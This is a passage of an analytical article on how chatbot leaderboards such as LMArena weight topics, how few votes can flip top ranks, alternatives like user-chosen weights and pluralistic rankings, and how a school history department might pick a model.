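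3. Split the votes on all other prompts in two as well, and fit an overall ranking on each half. With a single overall ranking, an error in a model's score would shift both of its political results in the same direction and look like agreement.
4. In each half, compare every model's wins on disputes with the number its overall score predicts against the opponents it met.
5. Convert the differences to points and correlate them between the halves. Repeat with many random splits and average the correlations.
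6. Use the differences from one half, after partial pooling, to predict the votes in the other. Compare the log loss with that of the overall ranking.

Suppose a model's overall score predicts 9 wins from 16 decisive votes in one half, but the model wins only 6. That is a drop of about 130 points. Because the standard error with 16 votes is 87 points, partial pooling with effects of 25 points would reduce the drop to 10, and the prediction for the other half would hardly change.

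For this reason the check would have little power on the disputes alone. With true effects of 25 points, the expected correlation between the halves is 0.08, while chance moves the correlation of a single split by about 0.14 in either direction. Even with the correlation averaged over many splits, the check would reliably detect topic effects only if their standard deviation were about 50 points or more. A correlation near zero would rule out very large effects of politics on the order of models, but not moderate ones.

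It could help even less with the 16-place fall of Kimi K2, because that model probably had about seven decisive votes in each half. Moondra and colleagues rank it 14th overall, so a fall of 16 places from there would put it 30th.

The check is much more powerful across all topics combined. An average mid-level category has about 35 decisive votes per model in each half, and effects of 25 points would produce a correlation of about 0.15, which is too small to distinguish from chance in one category. Averaging over Jung and colleagues' 53 categories reduces the chance error to about 0.02, so the public votes should be enough to show whether topics change the order in general and to estimate how large the effects are.

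## What a drop in one topic does to the overall ranking

How far a weak topic lowers a model's overall score depends on how badly the model does there and on how many of the votes concern that topic. To a good approximation, the overall score is an average of the model's topic scores, each weighted by the topic's share of the votes:

overall score ≈ share₁ × score₁ + share₂ × score₂ + …

If a topic has 10% of the votes and a model's rating falls 100 points in that topic but doesn't change in the others, its overall rating falls by about 10 points.

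### When the average is accurate

The approximation works because a model's overall win rate against a rival is exactly the average of its win rates in each topic, weighted by the topic's share of their battles. If a model wins 60% of its coding battles against a rival and 40% of the rest, and half of their battles are about coding, it wins 50% overall. Near 50%, the Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight, and each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, so averaging the rating differences gives nearly the same result as averaging the win rates.

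The weighted average of the topic gaps is a poor estimate of the overall gap when the topic gaps are large. Suppose model A leads model B by 600 points on a quarter of the prompts and trails by 150 on the rest. The weighted average puts A 38 points ahead. But A wins 97% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 46% overall, so a rating fitted to all the battles puts A about 25 points behind. The last 200 points of A's lead on the first group add few wins, because a 400-point lead would already win 91% of those battles.

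To combine prompts into one ranking, *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* predicts the win rate for each pair of models on each prompt, then fits a single set of scores to those predictions. This avoids the approximation of a simple average, though the average is close enough for gaps of around 100 points.

The table applies the average to a 100-point drop. The first three shares come from LMArena, which counted only the first vote of each session after the May 2025 redesign. The share for SQL, a language for querying databases, comes from *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. The share for disputes comes from Jung and colleagues' count (1,158 of 135,634 prompts).

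| Topic | Share of prompts | Overall cost of a 100-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25.8% | 26 points |
| Creative writing | 11.7% | 12 points |
| Mathematics | 6.9% | 7 points |
| Political and historical disputes | 0.85% | 0.9 points |
| SQL | 0.6% | 0.6 points |

Strength in one topic can likewise raise a model's overall rank. MiniMax-M1 won 82% of its decisive votes in mathematics and no more than about 51% elsewhere. Mathematics accounts for 6.9% of the votes, which is enough to lift the model's overall win rate to about 53%, a gain of 15 rating points. Scores near the top of the ranking are close together, so one strong topic of moderate size can move a model up several places there.

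### The political case

Prompts about political and historical disputes get so few votes that even a model that lost every one would drop only about 3 points overall. Kimi K2's fall of 16 places on these prompts might correspond to about 107 points, which would have lowered its overall score by less than one point.

A change of one point can still move a model by a place. On IT之家's list for mid-November 2026, the models in fifth to eighth place scored 1504, 1503, 1502 and 1501, and scores fell by only 5 points from 20th to 28th place. But the margins of error were several points wide, so nobody could have told whether such a move came from a drop on politics or from chance.

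A drop on political disputes would matter much more to a newsroom or history department where a fifth of the questions concerned them. At a weight of 20%, a 100-point drop would lower the overall score by 20 points, about 19 more than at the actual weight. In mid-November, about 20 points separated fourth place (1507) from 20th (1487). Someone who mainly needs a model to handle political disputes can therefore learn almost nothing from the overall ranking about how well it does so.

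### Whose questions set the weights

These weights depend on what visitors happen to type, not on a choice by Arena. Jung and colleagues attribute the large share of programming prompts, about 30%, to an overrepresentation of software developers and people who work on AI.

Voters picked a winner on 79% of the roughly 1,000 prompts that were just a greeting, which produced about 800 decisive votes, nearly as many as the 840 or so on all political and historical disputes. Users asked how many r's are in "strawberry" more often (205 times) than they asked about geopolitical conflicts (162).

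The greetings probably have little effect on the order of the models. If voters pick at random between two nearly identical answers, their votes pull all scores slightly closer together without favoring any model. A company can, however, train its model to answer a test question like the strawberry one correctly. Even then, a 100-point advantage on 205 prompts would add only 0.15 points to the model's overall score.

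Arena also limits how much repeated prompts count. It keeps only 25 occurrences of each of the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 prompts that are mostly greetings in various languages (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*). This removed about 8.6% of the votes at the time, which raised every unaffected topic's share of the votes by about a tenth. A topic with 0.85% of the votes would have gone up to 0.93%.

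But a cap on identical prompts would miss many reworded copies. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* looked for prompts with similar meanings in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no close match on any earlier day. Variations of "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Many of the other repeats came from users who asked several pairs of models the same question in one day.

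The weights give companies a reason to work on some topics and neglect others. A 100-point improvement in coding raises the overall score by 26 points, while the same improvement on disputes raises it by less than one. Companies therefore benefit from knowing what visitors ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this benefit in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

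"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment with three copies of a small Cohere model, trained in the same way except that arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. The copies' win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the two copies trained on arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

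Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show how much the data would help on the live site. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect but a weaker reason to doubt its direction, since the prompts came from the arena, where some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

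### Leading in every topic and trailing overall

The weighted average assumes that every model faces the same mix of topics. Without that assumption, the overall order can contradict every topic order at once, as in this invented example:

| Model | Coding | Politics | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 90 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| B | 3 of 10 (30%) | 63 of 90 (70%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

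A has the higher win rate in both topics, but B leads by 22 percentage points overall. This is because both models do worse in coding than in politics, and nearly all of A's battles were in coding. If each model's battles had been split evenly between the two topics, A would have won 60% and B 50%. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't prevent it, because it corrects for a model's opponents but not for the topics of its prompts.

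Arena protects against this by drawing the two models for each battle at random, without regard to the prompt, so models that are active at the same time get nearly the same mix of topics. In the example, half of the 200 battles concern coding. Under random assignment, A would get about 50 coding battles, with a standard deviation of 5. Getting 90 would be eight standard deviations above that, which in practice never happens.

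With realistic numbers, the remaining imbalance is tiny. If a quarter of all votes are on coding, a model with 3,000 votes will typically have a coding share within about 0.8 percentage points of that average. If the model is 100 points better at coding than at other topics, a difference of 0.8 percentage points moves its overall score by 0.8 points, while its margin of error is about 11 points.

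Arena samples some models more often than others. Under the policy it published in May 2025 (LMArena, 2025), a new model has a sampling weight of 5 until it reaches 3,000 votes, models in the top ten have a weight of 3, and most others have a weight of 1. These weights don't depend on the prompt, so they don't change the mix of topics a model gets at any given moment. But they concentrate a new model's votes in its first days or weeks, when the prompts may be unusual. Arena found that tester questions become more common when a new model comes out. During the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, many of the most frequent prompts were versions of the strawberry question.

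### When the mix changes

Random assignment can't give models the same mix of topics if they were active at different times. The mix of prompts has changed a great deal since 2023, and the clearest figures are for language. Singh and colleagues found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% in the twenty months to December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

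Suppose a model is 100 points stronger in Chinese than in other languages. If all its votes came from March 2024, its strength in Chinese would have added about 16 points to its overall score. If they came from January 2025, it would have added 6. The model's overall score could therefore have differed by about 10 points depending on when people voted.

The mix of topics has also shifted. LMArena reported a substantial increase in coding and hard prompts and a decline in mathematics and creative writing. The share of prompts tagged "instruction following" also fell, but largely because LMArena had replaced the language model that assigns the tags with a stricter one. Changing the tagging model affects the category rankings but not the overall ranking, which uses every vote regardless of tag.

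A small change in the mix of prompts can reverse the order of two closely ranked models. In LMArena's comparison of December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts and trailed it by 105 on Expert prompts. Raising the share of Expert prompts by one percentage point would move the gap about 1.1 points toward Opus, so raising it by five would put the two level. The chats that Arena began counting in May 2026 shifted the mix in a similar direction, toward harder prompts and coding.

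Retired models make the problem worse, because their scores still reflect the old mix of topics. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulation of four models and two tasks. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles are mostly about the first task, and the next 1,000 shift toward the second. In one version all four models compete throughout, while in the other D retires halfway.

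When D retired, B and C ended up higher than in the full record, and A and D ended up lower. B rose because D left after the first phase, so B never had to play D on the task where D is better. B's win rate against D therefore stayed near 90%. Had D stayed, B would have won about 55% of their battles, assuming two equally long phases with one task each.

The simulation shows that retiring a model can reorder the remaining ones, but it greatly exaggerates the effect. Going from a 90% chance of winning on one task to 20% on another is a swing of more than 600 points, whereas topic effects of 25 or 50 points seem plausible for most models. The simulation also has only four models, so each provides much of the evidence about the others. Losing one should matter much less on a board with hundreds.

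Losing most of the models could affect the ranking more. Singh and colleagues found that the site had effectively stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 entries. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and almost 90% of the open ones. In a second simulation, they limited which of seven models could be compared with each other. The ranking based on these sparse pairings misplaced four models, while one based on the same number of comparisons across well-connected pairings placed all seven correctly.

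In its reply, Arena disputes several of the paper's other claims. It says open models have 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%, and that testing many private versions of a model before release adds about 11 points, not 100. It listed no objection to the simulations of retired models and promised to mark such models clearly. Its policy then committed it to a public list from June 2025, and its changelog now refers readers to updates on GitHub.

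A public list helps outsiders check for this problem but doesn't correct the scores. To correct them, Arena could fit the overall ranking on recent votes only, or weight older votes so that every period has the same mix of topics. Either change would widen the margins of error, especially for retired models.

### How few votes decide first place

Even with a fixed mix of topics, the top of the overall ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes in which GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. Removing two votes reversed that order, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

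Testing every possible pair of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores and find the models on either side of the boundary, such as first and second place. Start with the closest pair.
2. Estimate, for every vote in the data, how much the gap between those two models would change without it. The estimate uses the slope of the fit, so it needs no refitting.
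3. Remove the votes that do most to hold the leader in front.
4. Fit the scores again without them and check whether the order has really changed.

Because of the last step, every reported reversal is real, although the search can miss some. The check took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

Both decisive votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Upsets like these lower a model's score more than ordinary losses do. If the formula gives a model an 85% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score almost six times as much as a win would raise it. For a model with 4,000 votes, removing one such loss raises the score by roughly 0.2 points.

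Two votes would then be worth about 0.4 points, so the two GPT-4 models must have been practically tied. A gap of 0.4 points corresponds to a win rate of 50.06%, so the order of those two models was never reliable, which a rank interval already shows. This makes the result less alarming. However, Huang and colleagues also found arenas where the intervals had put one model alone in first place and removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead.

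*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversed and added votes. The table shows how many votes each team had to remove or reverse to change first place.

| Data | Votes | Removed, Huang | Removed, Oyarhoseini | Reversed, Oyarhoseini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
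| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Vision Arena (images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | not tested | not tested |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

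The two teams' counts differ in four rows, perhaps because they handled ties differently or because one team's search missed a smaller set of votes. The 179 for WebDev Arena looks like such a miss. Reversing a vote has about the same effect as removing two, and in most other rows the last column is roughly half of the one before it. At that ratio, the 12 reversals for WebDev Arena would correspond to about 24 removals, close to the 18 that Huang and colleagues found.

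MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with several turns each, is by far the most stable of the language model rankings. Huang and colleagues think this is likely due to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also covers only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when there are few models with wide gaps between them. The basketball data support this second explanation, since removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changes the top team even though there is no doubt about who won each game.

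All these counts describe the worst case, in which someone picks the votes that matter most. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also changed up to 30 votes at random in the Chatbot Arena data, and the order barely changed. When they chose the 30 votes for maximum effect and reversed them, about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models switched places. However, Huang and colleagues cite a case in which replacing a much larger share of the votes, 10%, with coin tosses moved two models by up to five ranks.

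Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test but required a model to overtake its neighbor by more than both margins of error. This took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in Chatbot Arena, for example, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from 2 to 19. That is still only 0.03% of the votes, so someone who could choose which votes to cast or delete could produce a lead that looks secure.

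Removing a whole model has a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by 10 places. Deletion goes further than retirement, which stops new votes but normally leaves the old ones in the fit. If each model had a single strength and plenty of votes, deleting a rival would hardly affect the others. Large changes in rank suggest that many scores were close together, or that some models did unusually well or badly against the deleted model.

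A small topic can decide first place, just as a few votes can, if the leaders are close enough. The two GPT-4 models were 0.4 points apart and disputes made up 0.85% of the votes, so the second-placed model would have drawn level by scoring 47 points higher on disputes alone.

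## Alternatives to a single overall ranking

Readers could choose their own topic weights instead of accepting the ones that arena visitors happen to produce. Jung and colleagues built a web tool that lets readers do this with the July 2025 votes.

### Weights chosen by the user

The left half of the screen shows their topic map as a tree. Users pick the categories they care about and can give some of them extra weight. They can also open any category to read its prompts. The right half ranks the models by win rate on the chosen categories and updates immediately. A colored cell shows each model's record in each category, and hovering over it shows the error range.

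Jung and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented user, Priya, whose team is building a tutoring app for teenagers. She removes software and advanced topics and gives more weight to explanations suited to the audience. Of the two models that then rank highest, one is stronger in mathematics and physics but weaker in history and language, while the other is more even across subjects. She could not see this difference from a single overall score. However, Priya's ten models are in-house versions that no public arena has tested, so her team would first have to collect thousands of its own votes.

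The researchers also watched ten people use the tool, among them AI engineers, a security consultant and a university lecturer. In a 45-minute video interview, each picked the most suitable of ten models for a task, such as a customer service chatbot, and explained the choice. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found Gemini Pro did better in the categories that mattered for the task. Another, choosing a model for teaching mathematics, kept only high school and early undergraduate topics. This participant also discounted MiniMax's poor record on comparing decimals, because students could probably do that themselves.

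Some participants paid attention to sample size. One dismissed Kimi's 100% win rate in mathematics education, and another added related categories until the combined win rate was based on enough votes.

The interviews suggest that experienced people can use such a tool sensibly, but not that it helps them choose better models. Nobody tested the chosen models on the tasks or compared the choices with those made using an ordinary leaderboard.

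Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals, a poor understanding of the task or their organization's biases. A company could also search for weights that raise its product's rank. If a model were equally good in all 53 mid-level categories and had about 70 decisive votes in each, luck alone would make its average score in its five best categories about 70 points too high. That is twice the gap between fourth and 50th place on Arena's board of mid-November 2026. The best protection is to choose the weights before looking at any results and to publish them with the ranking.

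Giving extra weight to a small category makes a ranking less certain, even when the weights are chosen honestly. In the July 2025 sample, an average model's overall score has a margin of error of 11 points either way. If a history department raised the weight of political and historical disputes to 20%, the margin would grow to 26 points, because few votes concern those disputes.

### A ranking that represents large minorities

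Choosing weights helps only people who know what they need. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes a single list for everyone, arranged so that every large group of users finds a model it likes near the top.

The paper explains the problem with six models, A to F, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of users rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. The second population consists of ten equal groups with these orders, best model first:

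- ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC
- ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB

For each of the 15 pairs of models, 60% of users in each population prefer the model with the earlier letter. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only these pairwise results, so it ranks the models from A to F both times.

Suppose users try only the top three models, A, B and C. Everyone in the second population will try their favorite, but 40% of users in the first will try only the three models they like least.

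If each user voted only once, no number of votes could distinguish the two populations. The difference appears when the same person compares several pairs. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but in the second only half of them do.

The test that the paper applies to a ranking is called local stability. Take the top k models. They fail if more than one user in k prefers the same missing model to all of them. For a top four, the limit is therefore a quarter of users. In symbols, if W is the set of the top k models, then for every model a outside W,

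P(a ≻ᵢ W) ≤ 1/k,

where i is a user drawn at random and a ≻ᵢ W means that this user prefers a to every model in W. A ranking is locally stable if it passes at every k.

In the first population, 40% of users prefer F to A, B and C. This exceeds the 33% limit for a top three, so the Bradley-Terry order fails. Moving F up to third place fixes the problem.

Local stability allows any model to come first, because for k = 1 it permits up to 100% of users to prefer a missing model. It also accounts for how many users prefer a missing model, but not how strongly.

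To find a set of models that comes close to passing, the researchers adapted an algorithm from the theory of committee elections:

1. Build a lottery over small sets of models that represents the current users well on average.
2. From the sets in the lottery, choose the one that leaves the fewest users poorly served. A user is well served if their favorite in the chosen set is at least as good as their favorite in roughly a quarter of random draws.
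3. Set the well-served users aside and repeat for the rest, with about half as many places to fill each time.
4. Combine the chosen sets.

One method turns sets into a ranking by running this algorithm for sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, then listing the models from the smallest set to the largest and skipping repeats. A second method adds one model per round, chosen for the users who are still poorly served.

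The mathematical guarantee is too weak to matter for a short list. Under it, the share of users who prefer a missing model can still be about 16 times the limit for a single set, and about 64 times for the doubling method. In a top ten, 64 times the limit is 640% of users, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The second method has no comparable guarantee. The case for both methods therefore rests on simulations.

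### The simulation from Arena categories

The main simulation used the 20 top models in the July 2025 sample and its 20 largest prompt categories. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each category and simulated users whose own rankings roughly followed one of these. Each category's share of users matched its share of votes. A setting called φ controlled how far users strayed from their category's ranking. Each pair of models that a user placed in the opposite order to the category's ranking multiplied the probability of that user's ranking by φ.

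| φ | Where the Bradley-Terry ranking failed | Where the two new methods failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (users follow their category closely) | top 4 and top 5 | nowhere |
| 0.5 | top 5 | nowhere |
| 0.9 (users vary widely) | nowhere | nowhere |

The failures seem to come from one model, the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranked first in two categories that together made up 30% of users, but only sixth in the Bradley-Terry ranking. The top four and top five therefore left out the favorite of up to 30% of users, which is above the limits of 25% for the top four and 20% for the top five.

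Those users would have lost little, though, because the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall and second in the larger of the two categories. In sample runs with φ at 0.1, the new methods moved the preview up to second or third place, so two of the top three models were versions of the same Google model. The simulation shows that the Bradley-Terry ranking can fail the test with realistic category rankings, but this failure is mild.

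The simulation also treats each category's fitted order as its users' true preference. The smallest categories hold about 2% of the votes, or at most about 74 decisive votes per model, which gives a margin of error of about 80 points. Some of the disagreement between categories must therefore be chance, and the new methods would rank some models near the top by chance alone.

A real arena would also have to change how it collects votes. In a sample run, the doubling method used 39,080 users, half of whom made at least 24 comparisons, for a total of at least about 470,000. The July 2025 sample has only about 98,000 decisive votes. The one-at-a-time method used 74,150 users with a median of five comparisons, or at least 185,000 in total. Both methods choose each pair based on earlier answers, so an operator can't simply run them on old votes. They also assume that a person who prefers one model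 to another always does, whatever the prompt.

### A table of category ranks

A much simpler remedy is to list each model's rank in every category, with the number of votes and the rank interval beside it. Arena already publishes most of the data for such a table. Arena says it has always reported confidence intervals with its scores, and its help page explains how to switch to a category from the filter menu. But readers have to open the boards one at a time, so they can easily notice a high rank and miss the small number of votes behind it.

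With a fixed table, a company can still advertise its best row, but it can't choose a mix of topics that makes its model win, as it could with custom weights. The table also requires no new votes. But it cannot reveal a minority whose tastes are unrelated to topic. If the 40% who prefer F in the six-model example asked about the same things as everyone else, every category would give the same order. The method in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* could still find them.

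All of these alternatives give more detail but base each ranking on fewer votes, which makes it less precise. On one of Arena's category boards, the leading Google model has 1,022 votes and a margin of 19 points, so its rank interval runs from 1 to 13. Eight models on that board could be first, compared with three on the overall board. Each halving of the votes widens the margin by 41%, and a ranking for history questions asked in English by teenagers would require several halvings. Partial pooling recovers some of the lost precision, but only by making the category ranking more like the overall one.

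In February 2026, Arena also released Max, which draws on more than 5 million votes to choose a model for each prompt, much as the *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* router does. Max can suit someone who asks about many subjects, but it is less useful to a school that must approve a model in advance or wants all its students to use the same one.

### The case for one overall number

The overall ranking uses every vote, so in the July 2025 sample its margins of error are about a seventh as wide as those of an average mid-level category. In a small category, it can predict new votes better than the category's own ranking does.

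One public number also makes models easy to compare. Everyone sees the same order, and no company can adjust the weights after seeing the results. In the Arena simulation, seven models came first in at least one of the 20 categories, so if each company could advertise the category it liked best, seven models could truthfully be called the winner.

The overall order is also a reasonable default for someone who doesn't yet know what people will ask. In those categories, the overall leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first in ten and second in three. It would have been a good choice for a company building a general-purpose assistant, even though another model ranked higher in half of the categories.

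The overall ranking becomes a worse default as a user's questions differ more from those that arena visitors ask. This is a reason to publish category results alongside the overall ranking rather than remove it. Someone with a specialized use can start from the overall ranking and depart from it only where the relevant category has enough votes.

### Choosing a model for history teaching

Suppose a school's history department wants one model to help teachers plan lessons and to answer students' questions. None of Arena's eight occupational boards is for history. The closest covers life, physical and social science, and a model could rank highly there because it answers biology questions well.

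Jung and colleagues' History & Geopolitics category is a better match, but it has only about 79 decisive votes per model, which gives a margin of 77 points. Its models also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

The department should therefore start with the overall board. Because students ask follow-up questions, it should also check the board for multi-turn conversations. The table combines Arena's overall figures from mid-November with figures from its multi-turn board. The model names and the median cost of a task come from the overall board of 22 November.

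| Model | Overall score | Votes | Rank interval | Several turns | Votes | Rank interval | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | 1564 ± 25 | 605 | 1–3 | $0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 1545 ± 12 | 2,927 | 1–3 | $0.03 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 1525 ± 15 | 1,843 | 1–11 | $0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 1517 ± 8 | 7,395 | 3–12 | $0.14 |
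| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 | 1505 ± 7 | 9,462 | 3–30 | $0.01 |

Carbon leads Argon by 19 points in longer conversations, but the margin of error on that difference is 28 points, so it isn't clear from the votes which model is better. Argon has almost five times as many votes overall and costs less, so it is the safer choice. Muse Wonder could also be first on either board, but it costs three times as much as Argon and scores lower on both.

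Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have overlapping rank intervals on both boards. The 12-point gap between them in longer conversations may be real, since its margin of error is about 11 points. But a model with a 12-point lead wins only 52 of every 100 decisive votes, and Fable 5 costs about 14 times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Argon's lead over Flash is clearer. It is 40 points in longer conversations, with a margin of error of 14, so voters would prefer Argon's answer in about 56 of 100 decisive votes. The department now has two sensible candidates. Voters like Argon somewhat better, but Flash costs about a third as much.

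If the school only wanted help with letters to parents, it could pick a model at this point. For teaching history, it should run a private test, because the leaderboards include so little history and voters can miss mistakes that a teacher would catch, as they did in many of the mathematics battles.

The teachers could write 100 questions from their own syllabus before trying either model. Perhaps 20 of these should be on disputed subjects, with a note of the views a fair answer has to cover. They would then mark both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and record factual errors separately from their preferences.

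Errors are likely to be more informative than preferences in a test this small. If one model made 15 errors and the other made 5, all on different questions, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Confirming a 56% preference for one model would take more than 500 decisive votes. If the two models make about the same number of errors and handle the disputed questions equally well, the department can choose Flash and save about two-thirds of the cost.
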